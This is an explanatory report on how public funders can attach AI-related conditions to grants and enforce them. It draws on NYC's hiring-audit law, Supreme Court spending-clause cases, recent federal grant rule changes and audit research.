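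The $500,000 in the table also overstates the charity's loss, because a charity that loses a grant no longer has to run the service. If the shelter costs $480,000 a year to operate, ending the grant leaves the charity $20,000 worse off, plus whatever it still owes in rent and redundancy pay. Withholding $50,000 while the shelter stays open costs the charity the full $50,000. Withholding part of a grant, or demanding repayment of money already spent, can therefore cost a charity more than ending the grant.

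### The argument over cutting off funds

Funders control the chance of action more directly than any other term in the model. Pasachoff argues that US federal agencies should threaten more often to cut off money. Her article is about grants to state and local governments, but much of the reasoning extends to charities.

The most common objection is that a cut-off hurts the people the grant is meant to help. If HUD stopped paying for the shelter because of a faulty ranking tool, homeless people would lose beds. Pasachoff replies that a cut-off need not be total or permanent. An agency can withhold a percentage of the grant, or only the administrative money, and restore it once the problem is fixed. Sometimes it can pay local providers directly or move the money to an area that does comply. She also thinks critics should weigh the harm of a cut-off against the harm clients already suffer while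 the provider breaks the condition. If the agency never cuts funds, that harm continues. A provider that must repay misspent funds or pay a court fine also has less to spend on clients, yet few people object to those remedies for that reason.

These replies are strongest when the threat of losing money is enough to make the provider comply, so funding never stops. Pasachoff accepts that even a short or narrow loss can lead to job cuts and damage the service. A small shelter without reserves might close during a two-month suspension, and if it is the only one in the county, the county has no other shelter to fund. A county in that position would do better to withhold money for the software than for the beds.

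Another objection is that funding cut-offs strain relations between the federal government and the states, whose elected governments should be free to make their own choices. Pasachoff answers that a state that accepts a grant has made a bargain, and that holding it to the bargain treats it as a competent partner. Many breaches come from poor administration rather than policy choices. Enforcement can protect residents from their own state's failures. It can also protect neighbouring states, for example when one state breaks the terms of a water pollution grant and its dirty water flows into the next.

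Critics also worry about coercion and the loss of local variety. Pasachoff regards these mainly as complaints about the offer of the grant, which Congress should consider when it writes the conditions. If a condition suits one place badly, she would rather the agency grant a public waiver than quietly ignore the breach. She concedes that the bargain argument is weaker for local governments that receive money automatically through their state. The argument fits charities well, since they choose to apply for the money and have no claim to sovereignty, so the objection that matters for them is harm to clients.

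Pasachoff would cut off funding only for some breaches. She thinks cut-offs should be proportionate and should aim to bring the grantee back into line and warn others. She would consider them for a grantee that rejects the policy, disputes what the condition means, or has done too little for years despite warnings. For confusion and bad record-keeping, she prefers closer supervision. She thinks a dishonest official should be prosecuted or personally barred from grants. If a grantee is trying hard to meet a condition beyond its reach, she thinks it should get a waiver or the condition should change.

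Her claim that credible threats would raise compliance rests mostly on game theory and history, particularly the desegregation of Southern schools in the 1960s. She acknowledges that scholars have little empirical evidence about why agencies hold back. An agency known to cut funds may rarely need to, but a charity would have to see another organization lose funding before it believed the threat.

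### What counts as paper compliance

The right response depends on why a provider fell short, so a funder needs to distinguish paper compliance from failures that resemble it. A provider complies on paper when it produces the documents, posts or signatures that a condition requires but works as it would have without the condition. This counts as paper compliance only if the provider could have changed its practice and knew, or could easily have found out, what the condition was meant to achieve.

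A provider can comply on paper without lying. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explain how a gap between rules and work can persist in a well-meaning organisation. Organisations adopt the offices, policies and procedures that society regards as proper because doing so brings them legitimacy and resources, whether or not it helps them do the work. These formal arrangements often conflict with working efficiently. Organisations cope by *decoupling*, letting formal structure and daily activity drift apart. Managers inspect less and rely on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith".

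Decoupling could easily happen at our charity. An AI policy and a named AI lead help it win grants, but its caseworkers have too many clients to read every machine-written note. If the director checked whether they did, she would have to hire more staff, slow the service or admit that the policy is not working. It is easier to assume that caseworkers follow it. Meyer and Rowan's article is theoretical, so it can't show how often this happens in funded services, but it suggests that asking the charity for a longer policy would not help.

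The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how outsiders come to accept an organisation's own version of compliance. Her 1992 article, as summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, starts from the fact that the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers had to work out what compliance meant and how to measure it, and they set up policies and procedures. According to *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, measures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and eventually among judges, so employers helped to decide what counted as obeying a law meant to control them.

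Something similar could happen with AI, because there is no settled view of what an adequate bias test involves. If most vendors give their customers the same two-page certificate, funders may come to accept it as an adequate test.

But a symbolic structure isn't always empty. *Working Law*, Edelman's 2016 book, describes workplace practices that appear to forbid discrimination but do little to reduce it. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of the book, raises the question of when such structures might be effective. A complaints procedure that nobody uses this year may help a client next year. The existence of a policy therefore doesn't show whether it works, and the funder has to look at what staff do.

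Partial compliance can be hard to classify. Suppose a charity's caseworkers carefully read the AI-written notes for new clients but mark all the others "reviewed" without opening them. Calling the whole charity compliant or non-compliant would be misleading, so the funder should judge individual notes.

A misunderstanding can leave the same records as paper compliance. For example, the charity might send the county a bias test that the vendor ran on clients in another state, believing that this is what the condition requires, and change nothing about how it works. The county can tell the two apart by explaining the mistake, because a charity that misunderstood will then arrange a proper test. It is harder to classify a charity that suspected the vendor's test was not enough and avoided asking.

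A provider can do everything it was told to do and still lack the capacity to give a useful answer. Say the charity hires a competent analyst, but only 60 people went through its ranking tool last year and four of them were Native American. No analysis of four people can show whether the tool treats that group fairly. The charity files an honest report that doesn't answer the question, and punishing the charity won't produce more data. The county might get an answer by pooling results from several shelters. But if the charity then described the tool as "tested and fair", it would be using its lack of capacity as cover for an unsupported claim.

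### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 offers a chance to see how organisations respond to a duty to test AI. It applies to employers whether or not they receive public money, so it is not a funding condition. The penalty is a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote have had to get an independent auditor to test it for sex and race bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

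The audits report *impact ratios*. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with jobs open in the city.

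Nobody can tell whether these numbers show mass disobedience. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. It may also have sent its notices by email, or posted everything where the students didn't find it. When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City but kept them elsewhere, which is the nearest equivalent to turning the money down.

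Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The researchers can't prove that employers hid bad results, but the law gave them a motive, since a bad published result could help someone sue for discrimination.

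That motive affects the cost model because real compliance exposes an organisation to the consequences of what a test reveals. Organisations with the most biased tools therefore have the most to lose. A funder that demanded honest test results and then punished bad ones would create the same problem.

A later, more thorough search found more audits but not many more employers. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits published up to November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report estimated that over 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Many audits were also missing the race or sex of some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, depending on who those applicants were, the tools could often be breaking the four-fifths rule.

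New York City did little to check whether employers complied with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a state comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 employers' published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same employers. The city relied on complaints to find other cases, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to its 311 helpline never reached the department in charge. Officials had also failed to use their own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

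Finding one problem out of 17 is a detection rate of about 6%. The highest fine, charged every day for a year, is $547,500, so the expected loss is about $32,000 if the city always imposes the maximum. If the chance of action were 5%, as in the weak county in the table, the expected loss would fall to about $1,600. The estimate is rough because the 17 problems were only potential violations and all 32 employers had at least published something. An employer that published nothing probably faced an even lower risk of a fine.

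A funder would have some advantages over the city. It has a list of every provider it pays, and it can require each one to state whether it uses a covered tool, so that failing to answer is a breach. It can also withhold payment until a provider answers. This would remove much of the uncertainty behind null compliance, though providers might still disagree about which tools are covered. It wouldn't help with the 16 problems that city officials missed in documents they had already read. The city has since agreed to interview employers and, where appropriate, ask them to demonstrate their tools, which would let its staff compare the paperwork with how employers use them.

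## What the law lets a funder demand

A funder can bind only the organisations that accept its money, whereas New York City could impose its audit duty on every employer that hires there because a city can regulate. In the United States, a funder must also respect limits that the Supreme Court has set on funding conditions.

Congress attaches conditions to funding under the Constitution's Spending Clause, which lets it raise and spend money for the general welfare. Back and Cole (2022), in *Federal Financial Assistance and Civil Rights Requirements*, explain that ordinary laws bind people whether they agree or not, whereas the Supreme Court treats spending laws as binding only those who consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration’s Grant Terminations* (2026) lists four limits. The government must give clear notice of a condition, and the condition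 must relate to the federal interest in the programme, not be coercive, and not force anyone to violate another part of the Constitution.

### Clear notice

In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities relied on a federal grant law declaring that such people had a right to appropriate treatment in the least restrictive setting. They argued that Pennsylvania had accepted a duty to provide this when it took the money. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that Congress must state grant conditions unambiguously, because a state can agree to terms only if it knows them, and this passage read more like a statement of hopes.

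The condition "Use AI responsibly" would probably fail that test, because the director of our charity could not tell from it whether she must test the ranking tool, tell clients about it or stop using it. A condition doesn't have to settle every case, though. In *Bennett v. Kentucky Department of Education* (1985), the Court made Kentucky repay federal school money spent in breach of a grant rule, although the state argued that the rule was unclear. The health care rule is also vague in requiring "reasonable efforts" from hospitals, but it names the kind of tool, the characteristics to look for and the risk to reduce.

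Even a precise condition can lead to compliance only on paper, as the earlier example of a bias test due by 1 March showed. A funder can reduce that risk by specifying what staff must do. The condition "A caseworker must compare each AI-written note with the recording before anyone relies on it" is as clear as a filing deadline, and a provider could not meet it with a document alone.

### Purpose, pressure and speech

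In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court upheld a law that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The majority thought the drinking age was directly related to safe travel, one of the main purposes of the highway money. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, thought the link was too loose, since most drinking by young people has nothing to do with interstate roads.

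A funder could easily defend a duty to test the charity's ranking tool, because the tool decides who benefits from the grant. A duty to test the software that the charity uses to find donors would be harder to defend. Congress has sometimes applied funding conditions more broadly. Back and Cole describe how in 1987 it restored the civil rights funding laws' coverage of whole institutions, after the Court had read one of them narrowly.

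The Supreme Court has found a condition on federal money coercive only once, in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act told states to extend Medicaid to many more low-income adults. A state that refused could have lost all its existing Medicaid money, which was more than 10% of a typical state's budget. The Court let the government withhold only the new money. If Congress made all Medicaid funding depend on how states use AI, it would invite the same objection. Putting only a portion of the administrative money at risk would be much safer.

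This limit protects states because they are governments in their own right. A charity that gets most of its income from one grant may have even less freedom to refuse than a state does, but it probably could not invoke the limit.

A charity can rely on the limit on speech conditions. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court considered a law that funded organisations to fight HIV abroad only if they had a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of the groups feared that such a policy would make it harder to work with sex workers. The Court struck the condition down for American organisations. Congress may decide which activities it funds, but it may not use the money to control what a recipient says outside the programme. The condition did this because an organisation cannot profess a belief in its funded work and contradict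 it elsewhere.

The county could therefore require the charity to tell shelter residents that software ranks them, and it could ban chatbots from the funded service. It could not make the charity declare that AI improves social work, or stop it from campaigning against AI with its own donations. The county could require an "AI policy" that sets rules for how staff use the tools, but it might not be allowed to require a statement of principles that the whole organisation had to endorse.

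### Permission from Congress

Federal agencies face a further limit because the power to attach conditions belongs to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, lower courts have held that agencies may generally impose only conditions that Congress has authorised. The Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), a proposed rewrite of the government-wide grant rules, takes the same view of substantive conditions. It notes that some statutes let an agency head impose any condition they find warranted, while others define the permitted conditions narrowly.

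A funder's legal power to set conditions on AI can differ from one programme to the next. The health care rule has fairly firm support because the Affordable Care Act lets HHS write rules to carry out the Act's ban on discrimination. HUD would have to find equivalent power in the laws behind each of its grants. The Federation of American Scientists' idea of an AI risk assessment before each award is easier to justify, since the agency would do the assessment itself. A requirement that every recipient test its AI tools would need clearer legal backing.

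The Spending Clause does not restrict a county that adds its own condition to the charity's agreement. Part 200 lets the county add requirements it needs to meet its responsibilities under the federal award, and state law and the First Amendment limit what the county can require.

### Who can sue

Back and Cole describe two ways of enforcing the civil rights conditions on federal money. The funding agency can investigate and eventually stop the funding, or a person the provider has harmed can sue. Since 2001, the Supreme Court has narrowed what private plaintiffs can achieve in court.

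In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a Spanish speaker challenged Alabama's decision to offer its driving test only in English. She relied on a Justice Department regulation that barred funding recipients from using methods with a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. The Court held, five to four, that Title VI, which bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes, lets private people sue only for intentional discrimination.

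That decision matters for AI because a tool can produce discriminatory results that nobody intended. Suppose the charity's tool gives Black applicants lower scores because it learned from records that understate their needs. The director may not know. An applicant could not sue under Title VI, though she might have a claim under the Fair Housing Act, which the Court has read to cover some unintended effects. Pupils and hospital patients have fewer other laws to rely on. Where no other law applies, the duty to avoid discriminatory effects depends on the funder's willingness to enforce it, and the Justice Department repealed its own regulation on such effects in December 2025.

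*Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) ruled out damages for emotional distress when people sue under the disability conditions attached to federal funding. Jane Cummings, who is deaf and legally blind, sued a Texas physiotherapy company that had refused her a sign language interpreter. The company had to obey the conditions because Medicare and Medicaid paid for some of its services. The Court compared the conditions to a contract. Courts do not usually award such damages when someone breaks a contract, so the Court held that a company taking federal money would not have known it was accepting that risk. A man who sleeps outside because a tool misjudged him on account of his disability may have suffered greatly but lost little money, so few lawyers would take his case.

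*Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025) arose after South Carolina excluded Planned Parenthood from its Medicaid programme because the organisation provides abortions. A patient sued a state official, relying on a provision that lets Medicaid patients choose any qualified provider. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the provision did not give her a right she could enforce. It treated such rights as rare in spending laws, and the loss of federal money as the usual penalty for a state that breaks the terms of its funding.

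Two years earlier, in *Health and Hospital Corporation of Marion County v. Talevski* (2023), the Court had allowed a suit over nursing home care because the statute expressly referred to residents' rights. The wording of an AI condition would therefore affect whether clients could sue. "States shall ensure that providers test AI tools" would almost certainly leave them without a claim. They would have a better chance with "Each applicant has the right to have a person review an automated ranking", but only if Congress wrote it into the statute, because an agency could not create the right by itself in an award term.

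After these decisions, much of the enforcement falls to the funder. Someone with inside knowledge can still sue under the False Claims Act when a provider lies to get paid, but a client harmed by a breach often cannot sue over it. Client lawsuits also reveal problems. Without them, a funder has to find the faulty tool itself and then decide to act, which funders seldom do.

### A condition against AI laws

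A funder can use the same power to discourage AI safeguards. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which uses federal money to press states not to regulate AI. The order relies mainly on the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places that lack it.

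In June 2025 the agency that runs BEAD, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), removed many of the Biden administration's conditions, including a preference for fibre and several labour and climate terms. It also cancelled approved state plans and made states choose their projects again, and these changes left about $21 billion unspent. The order directs the Commerce Department, NTIA's parent, to deny the "non-deployment" money, meant for uses other than building networks, to states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allows. According to a passage quoted by Telecompetitor, a trade news site, these include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that force AI developers or users to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. Many AI safeguards require disclosure, so a state law that made housing providers publish their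 AI test results might count as onerous. Under the order, agencies are also to consider similar terms for their discretionary grants.

The administration argues that AI increases demand for fast networks, so state laws that hold AI back undermine the investment. McGrail (2026) argues in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* that the statute does not support this theory. Congress fixed each state's share by formula, and NTIA's power to decide whether spending is "in the public interest" applies to the state's plan for using the money. The statute never mentions AI. McGrail adds that the administration's reading would also let NTIA refuse money to states with strict cryptocurrency laws.

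McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group with a stake in the dispute, but his analysis does not favour the states on every point. He thinks the condition would probably survive the coercion test, because West Virginia, one of the most exposed states, would lose about 2.8% of a year's budget, far below the share in *NFIB*. He finds the link between AI laws and broadband a closer question, and thinks the condition's main weakness is that Congress did not clearly permit it. The same reasoning would weaken the case of a future administration that relied on the words "public interest" to make broadband recipients test their AI.

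The states might also struggle to challenge NTIA's decisions in court. Congress exempted those decisions from the usual law on challenging agencies, sent disputes to a single court in Washington, and told that court to uphold a decision unless it involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. McGrail thinks states could argue that these limits do not protect an agency that exceeds its powers, though the Supreme Court has recently left little room for that kind of argument.

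So far, delay has affected states more than the condition has. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told senators in February 2026 that states would keep the leftover money, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*. Stateside also found it unclear how the department would enforce the order. In April, Lutnick hoped to finish the guidance within two months. In June, members of Congress called the delay unlawful in a letter (Office of Rep. McClain Delaney, 2026).

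NTIA finally released a notice on 3 September. NRECA's *BEAD Supplemental Deployment Policy Notice Summary* (2026) explains that the notice deals with gaps in coverage, such as those left by companies that withdrew from the programme. The next day, Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported that guidance on other uses of the money would have to wait. The states with AI laws therefore still did not know what they would have to give up.

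In November, California accepted $1.4 billion for building networks, separate from the leftover money, while disputing the federal conditions. Consumer advocates had opposed accepting it, fearing that the federal terms would cancel out the state's net neutrality law, which stops internet companies from favouring some traffic over other traffic. According to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026), the state said it still wanted to enforce that law and its rules on universal phone service. The dispute is not about AI, but a state with an AI law could do the same and leave the federal government to decide whether to challenge it.

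### Ending awards at will

OMB and 41 grant-making agencies and offices published a proposed rewrite of the federal grant rules on 29 May 2026. OMB now issues the rules in Part 200 as guidance, and agencies give them force by adopting them. The proposal would make OMB's text binding without agency adoption, and any later change would apply to all agencies at once. OMB could then add an AI condition to nearly every federal grant with a single rule, and the next administration could remove it as quickly. It is unclear whether OMB has that power. Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026) points out that nobody had previously read the statutes behind Part 200 as letting OMB bind recipients directly.

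The proposal would also require nearly all discretionary awards to let the agency end them whenever it decides that doing so is in its interest. This includes when an award no longer serves the agency's priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination". Awards that a law guarantees by formula would be exempt, so HUD's homelessness grant to the county would probably be safe, but a competitive federal grant to the charity would not be.

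Brownstein's *“Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance” Proposed Rule Summary* (2026), by another law firm, describes several other changes that would affect an AI condition:

- An agency could stop work on an award for up to 90 days without ending it.
- An agency that ended an award at its discretion would have to give a brief reason but would not have to offer an appeal.
- The county would have to ensure that the charity did nothing that could seriously damage the government's reputation, a standard that the proposal does not define.
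- Agencies could not normally demand prior approval for anything outside a set list, so HUD might need a new law or OMB's consent before it could require approval of AI purchases.
- Agencies could choose to help private people who sue a recipient over a breach, which might offset a little of what the Supreme Court has taken away.

OMB argues that accountability for public money means taxpayers should not have to keep paying for a project that has stopped serving its purpose. It adds that federal buyers have long been able to end contracts in the same way. It considered stricter screening and closer monitoring but concluded that agencies would still need to be able to end awards early. Recipients would know the risk because the clause would be in the award they signed. OMB also accuses the previous administration of loading grants with ideological conditions, and cites the broadband programme,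 which it says connected nobody in three years.

Critics reply that the rule would make grants more political. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, argues in *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) that political appointees would check whether competitive awards advance the president's priorities, and could punish an applicant for its views while giving another reason. It says the administration has already cancelled grants over matters unrelated to their purpose.

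Both sides worry about officials who use grants to pursue unrelated aims, and a clause that lets any administration end awards at will does little to reassure either. It would also weaken the incentive to comply, as the 20% risk of an unrelated cancellation did in the earlier example of a county with strong checks. The clause could help a funder that strongly suspects a bias test was a sham but cannot prove it. However, other providers would learn little from a brief notice about "priorities" and could not be sure that honest testing would have saved the award.

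The law makes it much harder to end funding for some breaches than for others. Before an agency can cut off a recipient for race discrimination under Title VI, it must give notice, seek voluntary compliance, offer a hearing much like a trial, report to Congress and wait 30 days. If the agency could also end the award at its discretion, it might be tempted to skip those steps by saying the award no longer fits its priorities.

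A provider that loses a federal grant unlawfully may also struggle to get it back. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that claims for money under terminated grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but has no general power to order an agency to restore a grant. A challenge to the policy behind the termination belongs in an ordinary federal court. A provider may therefore have to bring two cases, possibly one after the other, and a small shelter could close before either ended.

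Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported almost half a million responses to the proposal. OMB had planned to apply the new rules from 1 October, but Section 157 of the stopgap funding law, which President Trump signed on 2 September, bars it from issuing the rule or a substantially similar one through 11 December. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to the American Public Power Association. The law also kept the government open, so the votes do not measure opposition to the rule.

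The American Institute of Biological Sciences reports in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that some agencies are writing parts of the proposal into their own policies despite the block. The National Science Foundation, however, dropped the provisions based only on the proposal. Senator Susan Collins and some House Democrats support extending the block, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up*. Another appeal to scientists, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warns that none of the proposed funding bills would extend it. If the block lapses, OMB can publish a final rule as soon as it finishes reviewing the comments, and the rule could generally take effect 30 days later.

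## How funders check compliance

Because fewer clients can sue, a funding condition depends heavily on the funder noticing when a provider breaks it. The earlier comparison of two counties assumed, for illustration, that a check had a 10% chance of telling real compliance from paper compliance in one county and a 50% chance in the other. American funders mostly check money and documents, so for a condition on how staff use software, the real chance is probably nearer 10%.

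### Seven kinds of check

Suppose the county adopts the condition suggested earlier, that a caseworker must compare each AI-written note with the recording. The table lists the checks the county could use, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What happens | What the county could learn | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | The director signs a promise to comply | The charity knows about the duty | Whether anyone follows it |
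| Self-assessment | The charity answers questions about its own practice | Who is responsible for the notes | Anything the charity doesn't know or won't admit |
| Progress report | The charity sends regular figures | How many notes staff marked "reviewed" | Whether anyone listened to a recording |
| Desk review | A county officer reads the charity's documents | Contradictions, such as reviews dated when the caseworker was on leave | Bad practice with tidy records |
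| Financial audit | An accountant tests spending and controls | Whether the charity bought the software properly | Whether the notes are accurate |
| Site visit | Officers watch the work and talk to staff | Whether caseworkers have time to check notes | What happens on other days |
| Independent assessment | An outside expert compares a sample of notes with the recordings | How many errors got past the caseworkers | Rare errors, and changes after the test |

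The order is only rough. An audit examines spending far more closely than a progress report does, but the county would learn more about the notes from ten minutes with a caseworker than from an audit.

Kids Company, a London charity for vulnerable children, received at least £42 million in central government grants before it closed in August 2015. The National Audit Office, which audits the UK government for Parliament, investigated that year and found that officials had relied heavily on the charity's self-assessments to monitor its performance. Officials had also worried repeatedly about its finances but kept funding it.

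Progress reports usually count what a provider produces. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, looked at reports from an Energy Department programme that makes homes more energy-efficient. The reports gave the number of homes improved, by heating fuel and type of occupant (GAO, *Grants Management*, 2025). Similarly, a charity running a shelter could accurately report the number of people housed without mentioning its software.

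An independent assessment can be small if errors are common. If 10% of the approved notes contain an error, a random sample of 30 notes has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 2% do, the chance falls to 45%, and the assessor would need about 150 notes to reach 95%. The assessor must choose the notes, because a charity that chose them could check them carefully first.

### What the Single Audit tests

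A state, local government or nonprofit that spends at least $1 million of federal award money in a year must have a Single Audit, under eCFR's *Subpart F—Audit Requirements*. An auditor examines the organisation's accounts and its federal awards together, so agencies don't each have to send their own auditors. The threshold was $750,000 for financial years that began before October 2024.

These rules leave out most of the organisations in our example. With a grant of $500,000, the charity is exempt unless it spends another $500,000 of federal money, though it must still show its records to officials who ask. The audit doesn't cover the software vendor because it is a contractor. A company that ran a shelter as a subrecipient would also be exempt, however much it received, and the county would have to arrange its own checks. Medicare payments for patient care don't count as federal awards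 under these rules, and Medicaid payments usually don't either, even though these payments are the main reason many hospitals must obey the health care rule on AI.

The county itself would have a Single Audit, and the auditor would use the Compliance Supplement, a guide that OMB normally updates every year, to decide what to test. According to its opening chapter, *Background, Purpose, and Applicability* (OMB, 2025), the guide sorts conditions into 12 types, such as allowable costs, procurement and reporting. None is devoted to civil rights, privacy or the safety of a service, although a programme can have "special tests" of its own. Since 2019 OMB has limited auditors to testing six types for each programme in the guide, or seven for research, counting the two types on costs and activities as one.

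Agencies advise OMB on which conditions auditors should test. Under the rules, OMB and the agencies must focus on the conditions most likely to cause improper payments, fraud or waste, or to produce findings that the agency will penalise. An agency that never penalises breaches of a condition therefore has little reason to ask auditors to test it, and without audit findings it will learn of fewer breaches.

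OMB's *Matrix of Compliance Requirements* (2025) marks each type of compliance requirement "Y" or "N" for each programme. For Emergency Solutions Grants, auditors test costs, matching funds, the dates of spending, procurement, the monitoring of subrecipients and some special tests. Eligibility has an "N", so auditors are not expected to check that the people who got help qualified for it. For the Continuum of Care programme, HUD's larger fund for homelessness, the monitoring of subrecipients also has an "N", so a county could fail to monitor the charities it funds without its auditor checking.

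HUD could bring an AI condition into the audit through the special tests, which are already marked "Y" in the matrix for both programmes. Auditors may also go beyond the matrix if an award's terms make another condition material to running the programme. But the auditor would be an accountant and would probably look for a record that caseworkers had checked their notes against the recordings. Checking that record is much cheaper than listening to the recordings, and a box marked "reviewed" might satisfy the auditor.

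The results also arrive late. An organisation has up to nine months after its financial year ends to submit its audit, so the funder might not learn about a fault from the first month until about 20 months later. Some audits for 2026 could take longer. OMB had not released that year's Supplement by early September, and auditors cannot finish the audits it covers without it, according to the *Important Notice* (2026) from BPM, an accounting firm whose clients were waiting for the Supplement.

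### What watchdogs have found

The government received about 40,000 Single Audits in 2023, but its database cannot identify organisations that failed to send a required audit, according to GAO's *Single Audits* (2024). OMB had not arranged a government-wide review of the audits' quality since 2007. Congress passed a law in December 2024 to require regular reviews, but by February 2026 GAO had still not heard from OMB about starting one.

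Funders can also leave known problems unsolved for years. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined $6.97 trillion that recipients spent from 2017 to 2021. About $1.17 trillion of it, or 17%, was linked to audit findings that were both severe and repeated over several years. A finding can concern weak controls over a large programme, so the $1.17 trillion is not an estimate of misspent money. In 2021, 213 findings from 2015 or earlier remained unresolved.

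Pass-through bodies often neglect their part of the work. In its 2025 report, GAO used software to sort 3,680 audit findings, from 2022 to 2024, about organisations that had passed federal money on. The largest relevant group, 517 findings, concerned missing, late or incorrect reports of who had received the money. Another 482 concerned the monitoring of subrecipients, such as failing to assess their risk or read their audits, and 333 concerned checks on whether subrecipients were eligible for federal money. Together these were 36% of the total. GAO counted findings rather than organisations, so the figure doesn't show what share of counties fail to monitor their charities. Auditors blamed inadequate internal controls in nearly half of the monitoring cases and staffing in about 8%.

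HUD's homelessness funding has the same weakness. *HUD Grantees Need to Enhance Monitoring of ESG CARES Act Subrecipients*, a 2024 report by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), covers the extra Emergency Solutions money that Congress provided during the pandemic. It found problems with monitoring or agreements at eight of the grantees reviewed and recommended more training for all of them. These grantees are in the same position as our county, and they were struggling with duties much older than any condition on AI.

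EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Post-Award Oversight of Grants* (2025) found that the Environmental Protection Agency had no controls to ensure that its regional offices monitored grants from the 2021 infrastructure law. The audit put the infrastructure money at stake at $22.6 billion. Auditors examined 40 grant files, and 39 did not meet the record-keeping rules. E&E News' *Watchdog questions EPA oversight of grant reimbursements* reports that another review found that nearly three-quarters of 39 payments to grantees lacked proper documents. In March 2026 the inspector general urged the agency to plan its grants workforce after losing staff, according to Government Executive (2026).

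When auditors question spending, funders may still decide to allow it. The inspector general of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, looked at a sample of audits that had questioned $64 million in costs. Officials allowed more than $63 million, or 98%, according to the trade publication PubKGroup. Some recipients may have produced the missing receipts later, but such a high rate gives future recipients little reason to worry about auditors questioning their costs.

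Inspectors general tend to look where they expect trouble, so these cases probably make monitoring seem worse than it is on average. But the cases involve basic tasks such as keeping files and reading reports. A funder that cannot do these reliably is unlikely to notice when caseworkers approve AI-written notes without checking them.

### Two experiments on auditing

Funders could check more often, or change who does the checking. Economists have tested both ideas in field experiments.

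In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken tested whether making an audit certain reduces theft from public projects. He studied just over 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money, each of which normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, he had officials tell a randomly chosen group of villages that they would certainly be audited and that auditors would present the results at a public meeting. To measure theft, Olken compared what each village said it had spent with an estimate of what its road had cost, based on local prices and wages and on samples that engineers dug from the finished road to estimate the materials used.

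Making an audit certain cut the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28% to 19%. Olken also invited more residents to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, in randomly chosen villages with and without a certain audit, but on average this made little difference.

Most of the losses continued even when everyone knew an audit was coming. Auditors found some fault in about 90% of the villages they visited, but more often in the administration than in the road itself, and poor record-keeping rarely leads to prosecution. In the villages facing certain audits, officials' relatives were also more likely to get jobs on the project. Officials seem to have replaced some of the theft with hiring relatives, which auditors were less likely to punish.

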